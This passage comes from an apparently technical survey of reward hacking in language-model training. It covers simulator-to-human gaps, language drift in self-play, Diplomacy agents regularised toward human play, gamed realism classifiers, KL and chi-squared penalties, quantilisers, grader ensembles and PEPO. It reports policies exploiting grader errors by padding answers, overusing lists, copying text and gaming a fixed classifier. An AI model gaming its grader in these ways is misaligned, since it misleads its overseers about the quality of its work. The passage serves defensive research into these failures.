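$$V_{\text{sim}}(\pi) > V_{\text{sim}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad V_{\text{people}}(\pi) < V_{\text{people}}(\pi')$$

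Skalse and colleagues call a reward hackable if a policy can do better on it while doing worse on the true reward, which here comes from real conversations. In a milder case, the policy improves with the simulator but not with people, so the training was wasted.

Suppose the dense message leads to a correct refund in 95% of simulated conversations and 60% of real ones, while asking one question at a time works in 85% of both. A program checks each refund without error. Training moves the policy to the dense message, so its reward rises from 0.85 to 0.95 while its success with customers falls from 0.85 to 0.60. The program scored each finished conversation correctly, but the average reward for the dense message was 0.35 higher than its success rate with customers, so the reward is corrupt. Neither a better grader nor more simulated conversations would help.

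*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) measured a gap of this kind for one agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks scored by fixed rules. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with real users, and between 82.4% and 84.4% with each of three frontier models playing the user. Two small Qwen models were too difficult as users and lowered its success rate by about 15 points. The agent had not trained with any of these users for the test, so the gap existed before optimisation could widen it.

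### Why cooperation is harder than chess

In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, sound self-play methods converge on a strategy that, in a balanced game, does not lose on average against any opponent (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*). Even a person who plays differently from the training partner can't beat that strategy on average.

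Self-play has no such guarantee in cooperative tasks, because many conventions can work equally well among players who share them. Two copies of a policy that always passes on the left never collide with each other, but either copy will collide with people who pass on the right. Nothing in self-play favours the human convention. As Bakhtin and colleagues point out, even unlimited computing power would not solve this problem.

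### Language drift

Researchers saw this in dialogue agents before large language models became common. They trained two agents on human text, then rewarded them for completing a task together. The agents' messages gradually stopped being normal English. Researchers call this language drift.

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, studied this behaviour with a guessing game. A speaker sees two cartoon scenes and describes one, and a listener tries to pick it out from the description. Both receive a reward of 1 if the listener is right and −1 otherwise, so the score is always correct. They trained each speaker alongside a listener, then tested the speaker with human listeners on pairs of similar scenes.

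| Speaker | Success with its own listener | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch on the game's reward | 98% | 50% |
| Trained only on human captions | 77% | 78% |
| Human captions, then the game's reward | 82% | 62% |
| The same, with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Caption model frozen, reward used only to choose among its captions | 83% | 86% |

The speaker trained from scratch communicated almost perfectly with its own listener, but people could only guess what its messages meant. Adding the game's reward to a speaker that already wrote captions raised its success with its own listener by 5 points and lowered its success with people by 16. A penalty for moving away from the original caption model recovered less than half of that loss. The best approach in the table kept the caption model unchanged. The speaker drew 20 captions from it and learned to choose the one most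 likely to identify the right scene.

Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three kinds of drift. Structural drift damages grammar, as when one speaker wrote "it is camping camping". Semantic drift changes what words mean, so a speaker might write "tree" for the ground. In pragmatic drift, a message is fluent and true, but the listener interprets it differently than a person would.

Pragmatic drift is the hardest to detect. To isolate it, the researchers made a speaker choose among captions that people had written for the scene. When training changed only how the speaker chose, people identified the right scene slightly more often than its listener did (92% against 88%). When training also changed how both agents processed the images, the listener's success rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%. In one case the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes, so a judge checking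 grammar and accuracy would have found nothing wrong with it. The listener still picked the right scene, perhaps because the two agents had come to use the phrase for a yellow hat.

Freezing the listener helped some speakers. Lazaridou and colleagues trained a listener on human captions, froze its weights and used it to provide the reward. The speaker with the KL penalty then succeeded with people 75% of the time instead of 69%. But one speaker that chose among captions succeeded 93% of the time with the frozen listener and 86% with people, so it had partly adapted to that listener too.

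### Restoring the language without new human data

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, used a translation task in which drift is easy to see. One agent translates French into English, another translates that English into German, and the reward depends only on the German. The researchers measured both translations with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation.

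Before joint training, the German text scored 15.7 and the English text 29.4. Ordinary joint training raised the German score by 11.3 points but lowered the English score by 10.2, and invented words such as "cfighting" appeared in the text. Freezing the English translator prevented the drift, but the German score then rose by only 5.3 points.

Their alternative, seeded iterated learning, repeats four steps:

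1. Copy the two current agents, the students, to make two teachers.
2. Train the teachers together on the task for a limited time.
3. Have the English-writing teacher produce translations, and briefly train the matching student to imitate them.
4. Train the student that writes German to work with the new English, then start again.

This raised the German score by 12.6 points and kept the English at its original level. The proposed explanation is that a student that imitates its teacher only briefly learns regular patterns more easily than odd ones. In most rounds, a separate language model found the student's English more probable than the teacher's, which supports this explanation. When Lu and colleagues stopped the procedure partway through and switched to ordinary joint training, the English quickly deteriorated.

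The length of each stage matters. In a simpler game with invented words, results were poor if the teachers trained too briefly, because imitation kept interrupting their progress. Results were also poor if the teachers trained too long, because their language had drifted before the students copied it.

Another remedy is to keep training on the original human text during joint training. With a low weight on that text, the German improved by 11.8 points but the English still drifted. Higher weights stopped the drift but left the German 0.9 to 3.6 points below the result from seeded iterated learning, which avoided most of this trade-off and needed no further human text. These findings rely on automatic measures of English, which could miss pragmatic drift, and the agents were tiny by current standards.

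### Diplomacy and the pull towards human play

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Everyone gives orders at the same time. A unit can support another player's unit, so players need to cooperate even though only one can win outright. The no-press version bans messages, so players signal their intentions through their moves. Under the scoring system that Bakhtin and colleagues used, equally strong players average one seventh of the points, or 14.3%.

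An earlier agent called DORA learned from self-play alone. It was better than people at a two-player version of Diplomacy, but in the full game it did well only with copies of itself. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, found that it correctly predicted only 29.1% of human players' orders. A related agent that began self-play from a model of human play predicted 37.8%. Bakhtin and colleagues also found that agents that started from human play could still move away from it during training. So although language models start from human text, that alone does not guarantee they will keep behaving in ways that work with people.

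Jacob and colleagues added a penalty that applies throughout decision-making. They first trained a policy $\tau_i$ to imitate human moves, then gave player $i$ the objective

$$U_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) = u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

Here $u_i$ is the player's expected reward and $\pi_{-i}$ is the other players' policies. This is the usual KL penalty with human play in place of the reference policy and λ in place of β. A larger λ keeps the player closer to human play and gives reward less weight. If the other players' policies stay fixed, the best policy has the same form as before. Suppose people play a standard move half the time and an unusual one 0.1% of the time, and the unusual move earns 0.1 more reward. At λ = 0.1, the best policy plays the standard move about 184 times as often as the unusual one. At λ = 0.01, it plays the unusual move about 44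 times as often as the standard one.

Jacob and colleagues prove that the policy's KL divergence from human play eventually stays below the maximum reward divided by λ. This guarantee is weak, so the case for the method depends on its empirical results. With a maximum reward of 1 and λ = 0.1, the limit is 10, which would still allow a policy to always play a move that people choose once in 22,000 turns.

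They first used the penalty in search, where an agent looks one turn ahead and compares likely moves before choosing. At λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human moves as accurately as the imitation policy and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of that policy. At λ = 0.001, it predicted human moves better than search without a penalty and scored about 5% more. A small penalty for departing from human play made the agent stronger, probably because the agent then made more realistic assumptions about the other players.

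Search with a similar pull also improved predictions of human moves in chess and Go. For chess players rated around 1900, accuracy rose from 53.2% with imitation alone to 54.3%. When the pull was too weak, accuracy fell to 52.4%. Imitation seems to miss some of the planning that strong players do, and limited search restores it.

### A tournament with people

Bakhtin and colleagues added the penalty to self-play training. Each player in a training game drew λ at random from a small set, so some played much like people and others mainly pursued reward. The resulting agent, Diplodocus, used this mixture to predict the other players, but chose most of its own moves with λ = 0.0001. The human data therefore made its predictions of other players more realistic but left it largely free to look for good replies.

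The researchers tested two versions of Diplodocus in a tournament with 62 people. Each of the 200 games had six people and one agent, all anonymous. The tournament also included two other agents, DORA and BRBot. BRBot had trained with six copies of a policy that imitated people. The ranks below cover the 43 participants, human or AI, who played at least five games.

| Agent | Average score | Rank |
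|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The margins are one standard error. The 14-point difference between Diplodocus-High and DORA is nearly three times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance. The difference between Diplodocus-High and BRBot could easily be chance. Bakhtin and colleagues don't claim that Diplodocus is better than the best human players. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and all chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest. Each also chose a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

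In a larger set of games between AI agents, Diplodocus scored 28% to 29% and BRBot 18%. BRBot's training partners copied human moves but made more serious blunders than people do, and BRBot probably learned to rely on those blunders. An imitation of people can be a much better partner than a copy of the policy and still have weaknesses that people don't have.

### What the human correction costs

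This correction needs a large record of human behaviour. Each chess model that Jacob and colleagues used had learned from about 10 million games in a 100-point rating band, and their Go model had learned from about 73,000 professional games. Popular games have such records, but a company developing a new kind of AI agent may have no examples of people using it. Imitation can also make a policy weaker than the people it copies. The strongest chess model imitated players rated 1900 to 1999, but it played clearly below their average level at most game speeds.

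A strong pull toward human play also limits how far the agent can improve on it. The unusual move in the earlier example might be a private convention that works only with copies of the agent, or it might be a discovery that people would find hard to answer. The KL penalty reduces both equally, because it depends only on how often people make the move. Jacob and colleagues prove that in two-player competitive games the agent approaches optimal play to within an error proportional to λ. AlphaZero, which had no such pull, became stronger than any human, although people often find its moves hard to understand.

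This limit may matter less in cooperation with people, since a strategy nobody else understands can be of little use. The result at λ = 0.001 shows that some human data can even improve performance. The limit does the most harm when a task has much better solutions than people usually find.

### When self-play gains carry over

Models trained by self-play without human data sometimes succeed with people. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on a negotiation game in which two players divide books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. In each round, they had the model play 500 games against itself, then fine-tuned it on the conversations that scored above average.

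In the cooperative version, both players earned the sum of their item scores. The model's average score rose from 0.7 to 12.1 in self-play and from 4.6 to 11.6 with people. When players earned only their own points, it rose from 0.4 to 5.8 in self-play and from 0.8 to 4.9 with people. The scores with people come from 1,175 conversations.

At first, the model reached a valid agreement with itself in only 6.8% of games, often failing because it broke the rules or invented items. Learning to avoid these basic errors helps with any partner. The training did not seem to teach it more advanced negotiating tactics, and some of what it learned carried over less well to human partners. In the cooperative game, 89.6% of the trained model's self-play games ended in a deal where neither player's score could be raised without lowering the other's. Only 38.0% of its games with people did, although some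 of that gap was due to human mistakes.

A model that started out better, after fine-tuning on games GPT-4 had played, gained less from self-play. When players earned only their own points, it initially scored 4.2 with people. Two rounds of self-play raised this to 5.8, but a third lowered it to 3.6, while the self-play score barely changed. This would be expected if early rounds teach the task and later ones teach habits that work only with a copy of the model, although a single drop could partly be chance.

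The strictly competitive version did worst. The model became better at reaching agreements with itself but did not improve against GPT-4. The guarantee for strictly competitive games does not cover Liao and colleagues' method, because the method kept and imitated successful conversations.

### Training assistants with simulated users

Developers of chat assistants usually simulate users by asking another assistant model to act like a person. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how well this prepares an assistant for real users. They trained several copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, that differed only in their simulated users. One simulator was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on the user messages in WildChat, a collection of real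 conversations with OpenAI models. Two LLM judges provided the reward in every case.

The assistant trained with the role-playing model earned more reward as training went on, but the 283 people in the user study preferred it to the untrained assistant 50.6% of the time, with a margin of 4.2 points. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained assistant and 57.3% of comparisons with the assistant trained with the role-playing model. The judges were the same for both, so the difference came from the simulated user.

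Models that role-play users tend to be cooperative, predictable and well organised in their messages. Real users skip steps, rephrase things confusingly and get frustrated. An assistant trained only with role-playing models therefore has little practice at recovering when a conversation goes badly. In an automatic test on real user requests, the fine-tuned simulator gave the largest advantage in creative writing, role play and editing. It gave no clear advantage in mathematics or coding, where a correct answer depends less on the conversation.

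Suh and colleagues also tried to make the role-playing model more realistic. In the same automatic test, the assistant trained with the basic version beat the untrained one 55.4% of the time. Starting each conversation with a real user's message raised this to 59.9%, and also giving the simulator a personality raised it to 61.3%. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 68.4% of the time. Using a larger role-playing model made little difference, but training with a fine-tuned simulator of 32 billion parameters raised the assistant's win rate to 75.0%. The test requests and the fine-tuning data both came from WildChat, which may have favoured the fine-tuned simulators, so the user study is stronger evidence.

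Testing an assistant with a simulator it has not trained with is an inexpensive way to detect the problem. Assistants trained with role-playing models did much worse with the fine-tuned simulator, while the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator also did well with role-playing models. Phan and colleagues ran this kind of test on MIMESIS, a simulator trained on human conversations and users' own accounts of what they were thinking. They also trained it to show 13 realistic behaviours, such as changing its requirements or refusing to clarify a request. Agents trained with MIMESIS averaged 29.5 points across eight tasks and nine unfamiliar simulated users, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. The MIMESIS-trained agents did better with all nine users, but these users were all models, so the result is weaker evidence than a study with people.

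### Graders that judge realism

A simulated user can also be trained, with a grader that rewards it for seeming human. *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) describes why this might be useful. Assistant models that play users convey most of what a task requires, but they don't sound like people. Some revealed 70% to 77% of their requirements in their first message, compared with 56% for real users. Simulators fine-tuned on human messages sound more natural but often leave out part of the task.

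Gul and colleagues started with a fine-tuned simulator and used reinforcement learning to keep it on task. To keep it natural, they added a reward from a realism grader, a small classifier trained to tell real users' messages from simulated ones. They compared several versions of this reward. A conversation passed their final naturalness test if at least one of three separate classifiers scored it 0.5 or higher for being human. They counted a conversation as valid if it passed this test, conveyed at least 80% of the requirements, ended properly and met basic quality standards.

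| Realism reward | Natural | Valid |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 68.2% | 27.8% |
| No realism reward | 42.0% | 20.7% |
| Classifier trained once | 11.3% | 7.8% |
| LLM judge, rating from 1 to 5 | 14.0% | 10.5% |
| LLM judge, comparison with a real conversation | 24.5% | 7.0% |
| Classifier retrained every 25 steps | 71.8% | 46.2% |

Using a classifier trained only once as the realism reward made the simulator much less natural than using no realism reward. In early experiments, simulators earned the maximum reward from such a classifier within 75 steps by writing longer messages in fewer turns. The LLM judges did little better. Retraining the classifier on the simulator's latest conversations removed the reward for these tricks as they appeared. This fits Gao and colleagues' untested prediction that retraining would help.

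Retraining a realism grader is relatively cheap because nobody has to label the new examples. Every conversation from the simulator is a negative example, and stored conversations with real users are the positive ones. The finished simulator, UserLM-2.0, is also cheap to run. Gul and colleagues estimate that 100 valid conversations cost $0.11, compared with $205.20 for GPT-5.6 Sol, most of whose conversations failed their tests.

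However, scores fell on two of the three classifiers, which the overall pass rate does not show. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, from 50.7% to 59.2%, but the score on a classifier trained on many simulators fell from 50.7% to 36.1%. A classifier trained to recognise this simulator gave the simulator's conversations an average 9.4% probability of being real, down from 25.3% before reinforcement learning. Real conversations averaged 96.4% on the same kind of test. Retraining prevented the collapse that the fixed classifier caused, but UserLM-2.0 still had recognisable habits that an assistant could learn to exploit.

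## Conservative training and what it gives up

Nobody can list every weakness of a grader or a simulated partner in advance, so developers also try to limit what a policy can gain from the ones they miss. Conservative training does this either by keeping the policy close to the reference policy, whose outputs the grader usually ranks accurately, or by lowering the reward for outputs whose grade is uncertain.

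### Penalising distance from the reference policy

A KL penalty and early stopping have similar effects. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty mostly stopped the policy sooner along the same curve.

A strong enough penalty can prevent overoptimisation, but it also limits real improvement. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) needed a penalty weight of β = 0.2 to eliminate overoptimisation against a single reward model, which significantly reduced the policy's final quality. Weaker penalties may achieve little, as Liu and colleagues found with weights of up to 0.1.

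Early stopping has no weight to set, but it requires a signal for when to stop. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) found that the obvious signal in DPO training, the loss on held-out preference pairs, led to a poor choice of checkpoint.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) argue in *Helping or Herding?* that a developer wants the policy to move away from the reference policy wherever the improvement is reliable, but a KL penalty limits reliable improvements as well as changes that come from grading errors.

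A KL penalty also gives weak protection against rare bad outputs. Suppose the reference policy produces a certain harmful output once in 1,000 attempts. A policy with a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the reference could produce it in about 75% of attempts.

*Correlated Proxies* proposes penalising chi-squared divergence instead:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - 1$$

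Chi-squared divergence grows much faster than KL divergence when a rare output becomes common. Raising the harmful output's probability from 0.1% to 10% gives a KL divergence of 0.37 and a chi-squared divergence of 9.8. Raising it further to 50% multiplies the KL divergence by about 7.5 and the chi-squared divergence by about 25.

Chi-squared divergence also comes with a guarantee about true reward. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the grader's score and the true reward on the reference policy's outputs. Measure both in standard deviations, so that $G$ is the policy's gain in score over the reference policy and $T$ is its gain in true reward. Then

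$$T \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(G - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Suppose $\rho$ is 0.8 and the scores follow a bell curve. A policy that samples only from the best fifth of the reference policy's outputs has $G = 1.4$ and $\chi^2 = 4$, so its true reward must rise by at least 0.25. For the best tenth, $G$ is about 1.75 and $\chi^2$ is 9, and the bound falls just below zero. True reward may well keep rising beyond that point, but even with a fairly good grader, the theorem guarantees a rise only under mild optimisation.

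The researchers tested both penalties on a language model, using a larger reward model as the gold-standard grader. The reference policy scored 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while training with the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and training with the best chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.94. The difference between the penalties is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty, so it is only weak evidence that chi-squared works better.

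*Correlated Proxies* found a larger difference in tasks with many steps. In one task, a policy controlled insulin doses for simulated diabetes patients, and its reward put too much weight on saving insulin. Giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changes the policy's actions, but it eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The paper therefore penalises differences in the situations a policy reaches, either instead of or in addition to differences in its actions. This requires a second network that learns to tell the two policies' situations apart. The table shows true reward, where values closer to zero are better.

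| Training | Glucose (thousands) | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −72.6 | −2.28 | −12.26 |
| No penalty | −599.0 | −57.38 | −29.57 |
| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 | −1.33 | −12.20 |
| Best penalty on situations | −47.6 | −1.15 | −10.24 |
| True reward used in training | −43.4 | −0.93 | −2.65 |

The last row can't be achieved in practice, but it shows how much improvement was available. The best penalty achieved about 85% of that improvement in the glucose and traffic tasks and only 21% in the pandemic task, where the policy set the level of lockdown. All the penalties prevented disaster, but how much improvement they gave up varied widely by task.

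The two kinds of penalty are the same for a chatbot's single answer, but they differ when a policy holds a long conversation or uses tools, because an early choice can change everything that follows.

### Sampling from the best fraction

A quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits optimisation without a penalty. It ranks the reference policy's outputs by the grader's score, keeps the top-scoring fraction q, and samples from that fraction in proportion to the reference policy's probabilities. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this with taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. A random choice will probably avoid the rotten apple, but a search for the highest-scoring apple will find it if the grader overrates it.

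The guarantee follows directly from the definition. In the closed form that *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives, the quantiliser's probability $Q(y)$ for any output is at most $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/q$. Let $h(y) \ge 0$ be the harm that output $y$ causes. The quantiliser's expected harm is then

$$\sum_y Q(y)\,h(y) \;\le\; \sum_y \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{q}\,h(y) \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\,\times\,\text{expected harm of the reference policy}$$

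With q = 0.01, expected harm is at most 100 times that of the reference policy. If the reference policy causes a serious harm once in a million outputs, the quantiliser causes it at most once in 10,000, but if the reference policy causes it once in 100, the bound allows it in every output. The bound holds whatever errors the grader makes, and a KL penalty gives no guarantee as strong. Under a KL limit of 4.6, the harmful output could reach 75%. This quantiliser's KL divergence is also about 4.6, but it limits that output to 10%.

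In the earlier worked example, the reference policy wrote a correct solution 30% of the time and a flawed but higher-scoring one 0.1% of the time. The top-scoring 1% of its outputs contains all the flawed solutions and some of the correct ones, so a quantiliser with q = 0.01 is wrong 10% of the time. It is wrong 1% of the time with q = 0.1 and always wrong with q = 0.001. The best choice is q = 0.301, which discards only the plainly wrong outputs and is right 99.7% of the time.

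The same limit applies to good outputs. On the harder problem, where the reference policy found the correct solution once in 10,000 attempts, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 can be right at most 1% of the time.

Best-of-n selection has a similar guarantee. An output can win only if it appears among the n samples, and the chance of that is at most n times its reference probability. Best-of-100 therefore causes at most 100 times the reference policy's expected harm. Quantilisers are still useful for showing that the guarantee depends on a reference policy that rarely does harm. *Embedded Agency* asks where such trusted distributions would come from. A language model provides a reference policy automatically, but confirming that it causes a given harm only once in a million outputs would take millions of checks.

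### Using several graders

An ensemble is a group of graders that score the same output. If their errors differ, disagreement is a sign that at least one of them is wrong. The simplest conservative rule takes the lowest score:

$$r_{\min}(y) = \min_i r_i(y)$$

The ensemble overrates an output only if every member does. Another rule, uncertainty-weighted optimisation, subtracts a multiple of the scores' variance from their average. The table applies both rules to invented scores from five graders, using a multiple of 0.5 for the second.

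| Output | Scores | Average | Lowest | Average − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, ordinary answer | 2, 2, 3, 2, 2 | 2.2 | 2 | 2.1 |
| Weak answer that one member overrates | 1, 1, 1, 1, 8 | 2.4 | 1 | −1.5 |
| Weak answer that all members overrate | 4, 4, 3, 4, 4 | 3.8 | 3 | 3.7 |
| Excellent but unfamiliar answer | 5, 1, 4, 5, 4 | 3.8 | 1 | 2.7 |

The average ranks the second answer above the first, and both conservative rules correct this ranking. Neither rule helps with the third answer, because the graders agree on it. The minimum rule also rejects the excellent answer because of one low score, while the variance rule still ranks it above the ordinary one.

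Coste and colleagues tested these rules in a set-up like Gao and colleagues'. A 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold-standard grader and labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. In some experiments the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. They trained five small graders on the same data with different random seeds, then optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against them.

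In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 outputs, both conservative rules prevented overoptimisation. With 44-million-parameter graders, the ensembles' final gold-standard scores were about 30% higher than the single-grader average when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. Simply averaging the five scores still led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy.

In reinforcement learning, the conservative rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 eliminated it without notable loss of quality, whereas a single grader had needed a penalty 20 times as strong. The graders' disagreement helps explain the result. With noisy labels, the variance between their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimised their average, but only by about 20% under the variance rule.

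Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google, reached a less favourable conclusion. They pre-trained five language models at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. This let them compare five-model ensembles whose members came from the same pre-training run with ensembles whose members came from different runs. People provided the labels for two of the three tasks, dialogue and summarising Reddit posts.

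The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data, but they differed much more on the outputs that optimisation selected. When two graders with different pre-training each picked the best of 16 outputs, they disagreed more than half the time. Optimising against ensembles of graders with different pre-training also gave better outputs. In best-of-n selection on the Reddit task, outputs chosen by a single large grader beat the initial policy's in 85.3% of comparisons. Averaging five graders with shared pre-training raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with separate pre-training raised it to 90%.

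After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the dialogue policy's answers were lists, although lists made up only about 8% of answers in the human preference data and people did not favour them. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied twice as much of the original text. In the third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so their scores did not reveal the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but not for outputs far from their training data, where all the members can make the same mistake.

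### Why the two verdicts differ

Both studies found that ensembles beat single graders, and much of their disagreement comes from studying different kinds of error. Coste and colleagues created errors by reversing labels at random. Random reversals have no pattern that all five graders could learn, so they favour an ensemble. Human labels can contain patterns, such as a slight preference for longer summaries, and all five graders learn to exaggerate them. The three judges from different model families that accepted most of the same wrong answers are a more extreme case of shared error.

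The studies also measured success differently. Coste and colleagues relied mainly on the gold-standard grader's score. If that grader also gave lists higher scores, a policy that wrote more of them would have appeared to improve. Eisenstein and colleagues used a large reward model too, but they added a judge not trained on the preference data, which detected more reward hacking. They also trained each policy roughly to convergence, whereas Coste and colleagues stopped most of their runs after 3,000 steps.

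The two studies also differed on which rule for combining the graders' scores worked best. Coste and colleagues got good results with the minimum, but Eisenstein and colleagues found it worse than the alternatives and usually got the best or nearly the best results with the plain average. Label noise may also explain this difference, since conservative rules help most when individual graders make large, independent errors.

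The minimum can also become meaningless for a technical reason. A reward model learns only from the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding 3 to all its scores for that prompt would not affect its training. If one reward model scores every answer to a prompt much lower than the others do, it always supplies the minimum and the rest have no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by training each reward model to keep the sum of the two scores in a pair close to zero.

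### Subtracting the grader's uncertainty

The variance rule is a rough version of a more general method. Suppose a grader gives output $y$ an estimated reward $\hat r(y)$ and a margin of error $u(y)$, and the true reward $r(y)$ always lies within that margin. The lower confidence bound is $\hat r(y) - u(y)$. A policy $\pi$ that maximises this bound on average satisfies, for any other policy $\pi^*$,

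$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r-u] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\hat r-u] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[u]$$

The first step holds because the true reward is never below the bound, the second because $\pi$ maximises the bound, and the third because the bound is never more than two margins below the true reward. The policy therefore falls short of any other policy by at most twice the margin on that other policy's outputs. If the best possible policy writes familiar answers with a margin of 0.05, the shortfall is at most 0.1. If its answers are so unfamiliar that the margin is 0.5, the shortfall could be as large as 1, which is the whole scale if rewards run from 0 to 1.

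Barla and colleagues apply this kind of pessimism to DPO, which has no separate grader whose score they could lower. Their method, PEPO, splits the preference data and trains a version of the policy on each part. When generating an answer, it gives each output a probability roughly proportional to the lowest that any version assigns it.

Suppose the preference data contain answer A but neither C nor D. Both versions give A a probability of 30%, but one has drifted to C (69% for C, 1% for D) and the other to D (69% for D, 1% for C). PEPO takes the lower of the two probabilities for each answer, which leaves 30% for A and 1% each for C and D. After rescaling, it produces A about 94% of the time. If both versions had drifted to C, PEPO would have kept the error, just as an ensemble of reward models does.

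Their theorem covers problems with a finite list of prompts and answers. It states that the amount of data PEPO needs depends on how well the data cover the policy it competes with, instead of on how well they cover every possible policy, as with DPO. For a single prompt, the relevant quantity is

$$C^* = \sum_y \frac{\pi^*(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{data}}$ gives the frequency of each answer in the data. If the best policy always writes one answer, and that answer makes up 10% of the data, $C^*$ is 10. If it makes up 0.1%, $C^*$ is 1,000, and the theorem requires 100 times as many comparisons for the same accuracy.

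PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off, while DPO's rose and then fell. At its best, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with PEPO beat its initial version 76.1% of the time, compared with 70.7% for a method based on chi-squared divergence. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the figures were 87.2% and 82.8%. PEPO also worked on a 34-billion-parameter model, the largest policy in any of these studies, though still small compared with a frontier model. The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark with an LLM judge, so they may reflect some of that judge's biases.

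### Improvement forgone

Conservative training need not lower a policy's quality if the policy would otherwise have been trained past its peak quality. Coste and colleagues got better policies from ensembles of graders than from single graders, because the policies stopped exploiting grading errors. Conservative training does lower quality when good outputs are as unfamiliar to the graders as bad ones.

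This is a particular problem for self-play, which is meant to take a policy far from where it started. Suppose the starting policy uses an excellent strategy once in a million attempts. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 can raise that to at most one in 10,000. Now suppose training uses a KL penalty instead, and the grader scores the strategy 1 and everything else 0.5. At β = 0.1, the best policy uses the strategy about once in 6,700 attempts. At β = 0.03, it uses it about 95% of the time, but it would do the same with a worthless strategy that the grader also scored 1.

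An ensemble might distinguish a good new strategy from one that exploits grading errors if its members recognised the good one. But members tend to disagree more about new outputs in general. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reinforcement learning reduced agreement between graders, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Conservative rules then lower the rewards for successful exploration as well as for exploiting grading errors.

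Developers can let the policy move further by using the latest policy as the reference for each new round, but this weakens the guarantee every time. With a quantiliser at q = 0.01, harm can grow 100-fold per round. After three rounds it could be a million times the original policy's, so the bound gives almost no protection.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) does not expect methods that make an agent optimise less strongly while it runs to be worthwhile, because they restrict all of the agent's planning. It is more positive about myopic training, which ignores outcomes beyond a short time horizon. This discourages long, elaborate schemes for gaining reward without limiting how well the agent performs over shorter periods. But it would not stop a policy from padding a single answer.

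### Running more graders

Five graders take roughly five times as much computation as one. This may not matter for a small reward model, but Liu and colleagues used as many processors for their reasoning judges as for training the policy, so five such judges would triple the total. Pre-training each grader separately, which gave Eisenstein and colleagues their best ensembles, takes far more computation because the developer has to build several language models from scratch.

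One response is to share most of the network among the reward models. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) gave a single 1.3-billion-parameter reward model three final layers, each producing its own score, and used the lowest score as the reward. Policies trained this way reached about the same gold-standard score as those trained with three complete reward models, and the shared model needed one pass through the data instead of three.

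Ensemble members that share a network are probably more likely to make the same errors, given that members with the same pre-training were already too similar in the Google experiments. Ahmed and colleagues used labels from a gold-standard model with random noise added, so their test could easily have missed this problem. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews several intermediate designs. One gives each member its own small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter, and works better against reward hacking than separate final layers. Another averages the weights of several reward models into one, so only one model has to run.

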